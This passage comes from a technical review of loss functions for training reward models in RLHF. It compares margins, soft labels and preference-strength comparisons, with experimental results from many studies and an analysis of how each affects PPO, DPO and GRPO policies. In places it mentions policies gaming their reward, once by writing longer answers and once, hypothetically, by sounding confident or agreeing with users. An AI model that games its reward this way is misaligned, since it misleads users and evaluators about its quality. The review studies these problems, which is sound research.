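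In the policy test, the reward models supplied the preferences for DPO. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter policy started at 3.25 and reached 3.26 with the plain reward model and 3.58 with the margin model. A 32-billion-parameter policy started at 3.31 and reached 3.51 with the plain model and 3.73 with the margin model. On a second benchmark, which GPT-4o graded out of five, the smaller policy's Chinese role-play score started at 3.87 and was 3.76 with the plain model and 3.87 with the margin model.

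In the 2026 version, Fang and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the plain loss by 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-playing, much less than the roughly 13% that the earlier version claimed for its full method. They also report that policies trained with the new rewards, for example by reinforcement learning, reached the best known results on two role-playing benchmarks. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), they answered yes to questions about hyperparameter search and descriptive statistics. These answers don't show whether they tuned the baseline equally or repeated the runs, because they could also answer yes to the second question by stating clearly that the results came from a single run.

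### Can an estimated margin reinforce mistakes?

An annotator's strength label adds information that the comparisons alone don't contain. A margin computed from reward models' scores comes from the same comparisons that will train the new model, so it may only repeat what those models learned, including their errors.

For the voting method, the effect follows from the loss. Let a be the ten models' mean gap for answer A over answer B. A label that favours A then has margin a, and a label that favours B has margin −a. If a share q of annotators chooses A, the loss is lowest at

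Δ = log(q / (1 − q)) + a.

In the worked example, a was 0.4. If 60% of people choose A, the log odds are also about 0.4, and the new model learns a gap of 0.8. When the votes are right about every pair, all gaps double, and a stronger KL penalty can cancel the doubling.

Now suppose that 60% of people choose A, but the ten models wrongly score B higher by 1. The best gap becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the new model also scores B higher, however many labels it is trained on. With enough labels, the plain loss would have corrected this mistake. Replacing negative margins with zero reduces the error, giving a best gap of about 0.03 in A's favour.

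Using ten models helps only with errors that differ between them. These ten shared a base model and a dataset and differed only in the order of training. A random error in one model's score will mostly average out, but if all ten have learned to overrate long answers, they will agree and the standard deviation will be small. The evidence from GPT-4 shows that the votes are informative on average but doesn't rule out shared biases. Each model had also trained on the pairs it then scored. A developer could avoid that by splitting the data and scoring each part with models trained on the rest.

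The batch margin and APLOT carry a different risk. Both give larger margins to pairs that the model can't yet separate or ranks against the label, so they make it learn wrong labels faster. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting 20% of the labels in a training set of 20,000 pairs. The margin did no visible harm on Unified-Feedback, where APLOT scored 71.8% and the plain loss 71.5%. On HHH-Alignment, APLOT scored 81.8% and the plain loss 72.9%, but a constant margin of 1 reached 77.6%. Random label errors are also the easiest kind to tolerate, because they don't push the model in a consistent direction.

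Basing the margin on a whole batch prevents one unusual score from setting its own target, but it doesn't add any outside information. Under Qin and colleagues' rule, the target also moves with the batch mean, so a pair below the mean gets a push of more than 0.5 however wide its gap is. In a batch with a mean gap of 10, a pair with a gap of 9 gets a push of 0.73, compared with 0.0001 under the plain loss. There is therefore no natural point at which the gaps' growth slows, and training for more than one epoch could inflate the scores considerably.

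Soft labels have the best experimental support of the three replies, since they stabilised PPO in the Fudan experiments and the margin alone did not. But this method uses the same ten models to identify doubtful labels, so it would also fail to correct a bias they all share.

*AMaPO*, a method for training policies directly, is based on a related criticism, that existing margins produce needlessly large gradients on correctly ranked pairs and too little correction on misranked ones. It adjusts the margin for each pair to shift training towards the misranked pairs, so the result again depends on correct labels.

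One way to avoid this circularity is to judge the estimates against data that wasn't used to produce them. *DORM* (2025) does this for weights rather than margins. It sets each pair's initial weight from the model's uncertainty and from disagreement between predictions, then adjusts the weights to improve performance on validation data. A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on 50,000 pairs scored 90.5% on RewardBench. The score doesn't show how much the validation step contributed, and that step can only correct errors that the validation labels don't share.

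*ResponseRank* (2025) uses outside signals of preference strength. It recommends learning a scale for each pair from the comparisons alone only when no reliable signal exists. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger.

A developer can test any of these methods by shuffling the estimated margins among the pairs and training again. If accuracy stays the same, the benefit comes from wider reward gaps in general, and a constant margin would work just as well.

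## Do these losses lead to better-behaved models?

A change to the loss can make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy trained on it, or change the policy without raising accuracy. In experiments that trained policies with and without a margin, weights or soft labels, the effects ranged from no detectable difference to a win rate of about 60%. Some of the larger gains may come from moving the policy further from its starting point, which a developer can also do by lowering the KL penalty.

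### Order, scale and spread

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a margin that widens every gap without changing the order doesn't affect it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

PPO with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r/β), so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and A scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their PPO runs, the best policy writes A 88% of the time. If a margin doubles the gap to 0.2, the share rises to 98%, even though the reward model still ranks A above B as before.

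Wider gaps will improve the policy if the penalty was too strong, but will make overoptimisation worse if it was too weak. A fair comparison of two losses therefore requires tuning β separately for each, or comparing policies at the same distance from the starting model.

Some training methods rescale the scores first. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes PPO runs that standardise each score using the mean and variance of the previous 1,000. This cancels the effect of doubling every score, but the variance also includes arbitrary differences between prompts. If the scores for each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 3, the overall standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.2. Standardising then shrinks the gaps between scores for the same prompt to less than a third of their size, whereas the gaps would stay the same if the prompts'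 averages were equal. Two reward models with identical gaps can therefore train policies under very different effective penalties.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the mean score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as do scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, or 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. A prompt whose answers differ greatly in score therefore has no more influence than one whose answers barely differ, so GRPO discards much of what a strength-based margin adds.

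GRPO preserves the relative spacing of scores within a prompt. If a margin produces two clusters, as Llama 2's may have done, the four scores might be 0, 1, 9 and 10. GRPO turns these into −1.10, −0.88, 0.88 and 1.10. The second-best answer then gets 80% of the best answer's reward, compared with a third when scores are evenly spaced, so training does less to favor the best answer over the second best.

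### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

Malik and colleagues started all their PPO runs from an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks. The table groups their 17 reward models by how well they matched this model and its training prompts. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tasks, so the last two columns aren't comparable.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
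|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones, matching | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three weak ones, matching | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three with a different base model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

Very poor reward models harm the policy. Among the nine good ones, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the policies' PPO results is about −0.26, compared with 0.71 for best-of-16, though both figures are imprecise with only nine models. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several hyperparameter settings for each reward model, which should remove some of the effect of scale. A half-point gain in accuracy, like that from Llama 2's margin, is tiny compared with the 19-point range over which the PPO results were flat. But the nine tasks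 largely measure skills such as mathematics and coding, so they could miss an improvement in tone or tact.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a clearer link between reward model accuracy and policy quality in an artificial setting. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each of the 90 pairs, they divided the improvement of a policy trained on the copy by the improvement of a policy trained on the true measure, scoring both policies by the true measure. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Copies with similar accuracy still led to policies of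 quite different quality.

A simple model can estimate how much a small gain in accuracy could improve the selected answers. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, an accuracy of a corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(a − ½)) between score and quality. The correlation is 0.59 at 70% accuracy and 0.61 at 71%. Best-of-16 would then select answers 1.04 and 1.08 standard deviations better than average, respectively. If the two models selected from separately sampled answers, a perfect judge would prefer the more accurate model's selections about 51.4% of the time. Distinguishing this from 50% would take roughly 5,000 prompts, so most of the policy experiments described so far could not have detected a one-point gain in accuracy.

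Real errors can be worse than independent noise. In this simple model, stronger selection always improves true quality, but Wen and colleagues found combinations in which the true score fell as selection became stronger.

For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, while for PPO they compared a very good answer with a middling one. The researchers suggest this is because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model has to judge those correctly. Llama 2's margin helped most when the answers clearly differed, but a policy that already writes good answers may benefit more from finer distinctions.

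Razin and colleagues study another property, reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for a policy's likely answers to one prompt. They prove that the time policy training needs to achieve a given improvement grows at least as fast as variance^(−1/3). If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises by a factor of ten. Doubling all scores would quadruple the variance, so they put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

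In their main experiment, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. They then used each of the six to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a relative of the REINFORCE algorithm. The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly.

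After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which had its rewards deliberately flattened. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

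None of these reward models used a margin, but the theory suggests that one could help only if it separated the policy's likely answers more than it separated other answers. Widening all gaps equally does nothing once the scores are on a common scale. If the scores form two clusters and the policy's answers to a prompt fall into both, the variance is high. If the answers all fall into one cluster, the variance may be close to zero and the policy will learn little.

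A reward model can also suit one policy and not another. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models, the best reward model depended on the language model. Scores from the reward model with the highest variance rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

Other studies also find that how well a reward model's score predicts the policy's results depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies using GRPO with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the study's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the top reward models' RewardBench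 scores and their results in RLHF.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce policies with better Arena Hard scores. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the largest one.

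*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose an answer. These models' accuracy correlated with policy results at only 0.22 to 0.38 across three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.95 when the score also reflected whether the reasoning was sound. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives less weight to ranking errors that do little harm during policy training. This usually improves the correlation with policy results, though the correlation can still be weak.

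### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* compares accuracy with the quality of generated text more directly than most papers. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues test several margins on policies, including some that need no numerical strength labels.

An annotator sees two comparisons, which may concern different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. For example, A may beat B on a medical question while C beats D on a request for a poem. If the first preference is stronger, the score gap between A and B should exceed the gap between C and D. Gaps can be compared across prompts, even though scores can't, because each prompt's arbitrary constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

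The weaker pair's current gap then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak).

Training treats Δ_weak as a fixed number because it could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. If the stronger pair has a gap of 1 and the weaker pair has a gap of 0.6, the stronger pair gets a push of 0.40, compared with 0.27 without a margin. If the weaker pair's gap is 2 instead, the push on the stronger pair rises to 0.73.

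The same loss could train a reward model, but the researchers tested it only with DPO. The margins made training unstable, so the researchers computed them with a slowly updated copy of the policy and limited them to between 0 and 10.

The comparisons were chosen in two ways. Random sampling pairs preferences at random. Iterative sampling compares each preference with two weaker ones, so that each appears equally often as the stronger. Only the stronger preference in each comparison contributes a gradient, so random sampling also gives stronger preferences more weight. With twice as many comparisons as preferences, the strongest preference contributes about four times, one of middling strength about twice, and the weakest almost never. With random sampling, the method therefore combines a margin with something close to a scaled loss.

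The main experiment used differences between UltraFeedback's ratings to decide which preference was stronger, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. UltraRM was the judge for the win rates. The ± figures are confidence intervals from six runs.

| DPO version | Accuracy on test pairs, % | Wins against plain DPO, % | Length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2 ± 0.2 | – | 11.7 ± 0.7 |
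| Margin of 1 | 71.2 ± 0.3 | 54.9 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9 ± 0.3 | 61.3 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |
| Scaled by ratings | 72.1 ± 0.2 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 11.0 ± 0.8 |
| Preference comparisons, iterative | 80.0 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| Preference comparisons, random | 71.1 ± 0.2 | 62.4 ± 1.1 | 14.2 ± 1.1 |

Iterative sampling had by far the highest accuracy but came third in wins, and the version with the most wins was no more accurate than plain DPO. The researchers explain that iterative sampling gets more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones, and suggest that it overfits to noisy weak preferences. When they replaced the strength labels with random ones, its accuracy rose slightly while its win rate fell. Its high accuracy therefore seems to come from how it samples pairs, not from the strength labels.

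The margin of 1 left accuracy unchanged but still won 54.9% of comparisons. One would expect this if the margin mainly moved the policy further, since every version used β = 0.1. For a pair on which 75% of annotators agree, a margin of 1 raises the best gap from 1.10 to 1.78. Plain DPO with β ≈ 0.06 would move the policy equally far on that pair. Comparing each margin with plain DPO at several values of β would show how much of its advantage remains.

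Training time also complicates the result, because the methods based on preference comparisons took twice as many training steps as the others. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained the other versions for two epochs. The win rate fell to 56.1% for the margin from ratings and rose to 59.5% for the scaled loss, even though the scaled loss's accuracy dropped by two points. Neither reached 62.4%, so extra steps alone don't explain the result on the full dataset.

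Differences in training may explain more of the gain on a smaller dataset of 7,500 preferences. With random sampling and the same number of steps as the other versions, the new method won 57% of comparisons, while a margin based on ratings won 60%. The new method reached 77% only with four to eight times as many training comparisons, and the other versions had no matching increase in training. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of training comparisons increased.

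UltraRM's developers trained it on UltraFeedback with margins from the same ratings, so it isn't an independent judge. Chittepu and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 1,997 prompts. Against plain DPO, random sampling won 64.3% of comparisons, the margin from ratings won 62.8%, and the margin of 1 won 59.4%. This supports the finding that margins change the policy in ways that raise its reward-model scores, but a lead of 1.5 percentage points in a single run is weak evidence that random sampling works better than the margin from ratings.

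A further test used GPT-4.1 to judge which of 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences were stronger. Its judgments matched the order implied by the ratings 75.4% of the time. Random sampling won 62.2 ± 1.8% of comparisons with plain DPO, compared with 56.9 ± 1.5% for the margin from ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, their intervals overlapped, at 11.1 ± 1.2% and 10.4 ± 1.1%. The scaled loss had the highest accuracy but won only 50.7 ± 1.8% of comparisons with plain DPO. None of these experiments used strength comparisons made by people, so it is uncertain how consistently human annotators could make them.

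### Evidence from trained policies

The table lists the main experiments on changes to the loss and whether each one showed an effect on the policy. Gains are relative to the plain loss unless noted.

| Study | Change | Policy trained? | Judge or test | Effect | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Grouping and averaging | Yes, but not without the change | Held-out human labels | Better accuracy and loss | No figures |
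| Llama 2 | Margin from strength labels | No comparison | Held-out human labels | +0.4 to +0.5 points of accuracy | No error bars |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Margin; scaled loss | DPO | GPT-4, AlpacaEval 2 | +0.7; +0.6 points | Standard error about 1.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Soft labels | DPO | GPT-4, MT-Bench | About 0 to +0.17 out of ten on UltraFeedback | 160 questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Estimated margin, corrected labels | PPO | GPT-4 | Better answers to harmful prompts, smaller difference on ordinary ones | 200 prompts, no repeated runs |
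| Qin and colleagues | Batch margin | No, best-of-n | GPT-4 and a larger reward model | Win rate above 50% | 500 prompts, no repeated runs |
| Li and colleagues | Optimal-transport margin | PPO | Nine benchmarks | +1.7 points over Skywork's reward model | Different teams, no repeated runs |
| Fang and colleagues | Margin from the model's own knowledge | DPO | CharacterEval | +0.32 and +0.22 at two model sizes | Number of runs unclear |
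| Zhu, Frick and colleagues | Plackett–Luce | Yes, but no pairwise version | GPT-4, MT-Bench | +0.28 out of ten over the starting model | Can't isolate the loss |
| Katkuri and colleagues | Plackett–Luce or split rankings | Yes, robot arms | Task success | No consistent winner | Best of three list lengths |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Margins; scaled loss; preference comparisons | DPO | UltraRM | 53.7% to 62.4% wins over plain DPO | ±0.3 to ±1.2 points, six runs |

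None of these studies compares policies trained with and without per-prompt averaging. InstructGPT's developers reported its benefit only for the reward model, and the success of their policies doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. Lambert's chapter describes averaging, margins and the Plackett–Luce loss, but reports no test of how any of them affects the policy.

A suitable test would need rankings of different lengths. A developer could train two reward models on them, one with a flat mean over all comparisons and one with per-prompt averaging, keeping each prompt's comparisons in the same training step for both. The developer could then train a policy against each reward model, tune the KL penalty separately for each, and compare the policies on the kinds of prompts that had long rankings and on those that had short ones. Grouping the comparisons in both runs would separate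 the effect of the weights from the reduction in overfitting that comes from grouping.

Most of the policy tests measure helpfulness or general ability. The clearest test of harmlessness in the table is by Wang and colleagues, who found that a margin alone improved the answers to 100 harmful prompts. Their runs had no KL penalty, so this result doesn't show whether the margin would still help alongside a tuned KL penalty.

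Chittepu and colleagues measured safety only as accuracy on prepared pairs of answers. With rating-based labels, random sampling raised the RewardBench Safety score from 71.5 to 81.9, but with GPT-4.1's labels it scored 62.5, compared with 64.1 for plain DPO. A model that can recognise the safer of two answers may still write unsafe ones. None of the policy results in the table measures honesty separately, so a policy could win more comparisons by sounding more confident or agreeing more readily with the user, and these tests might count that as an improvement.
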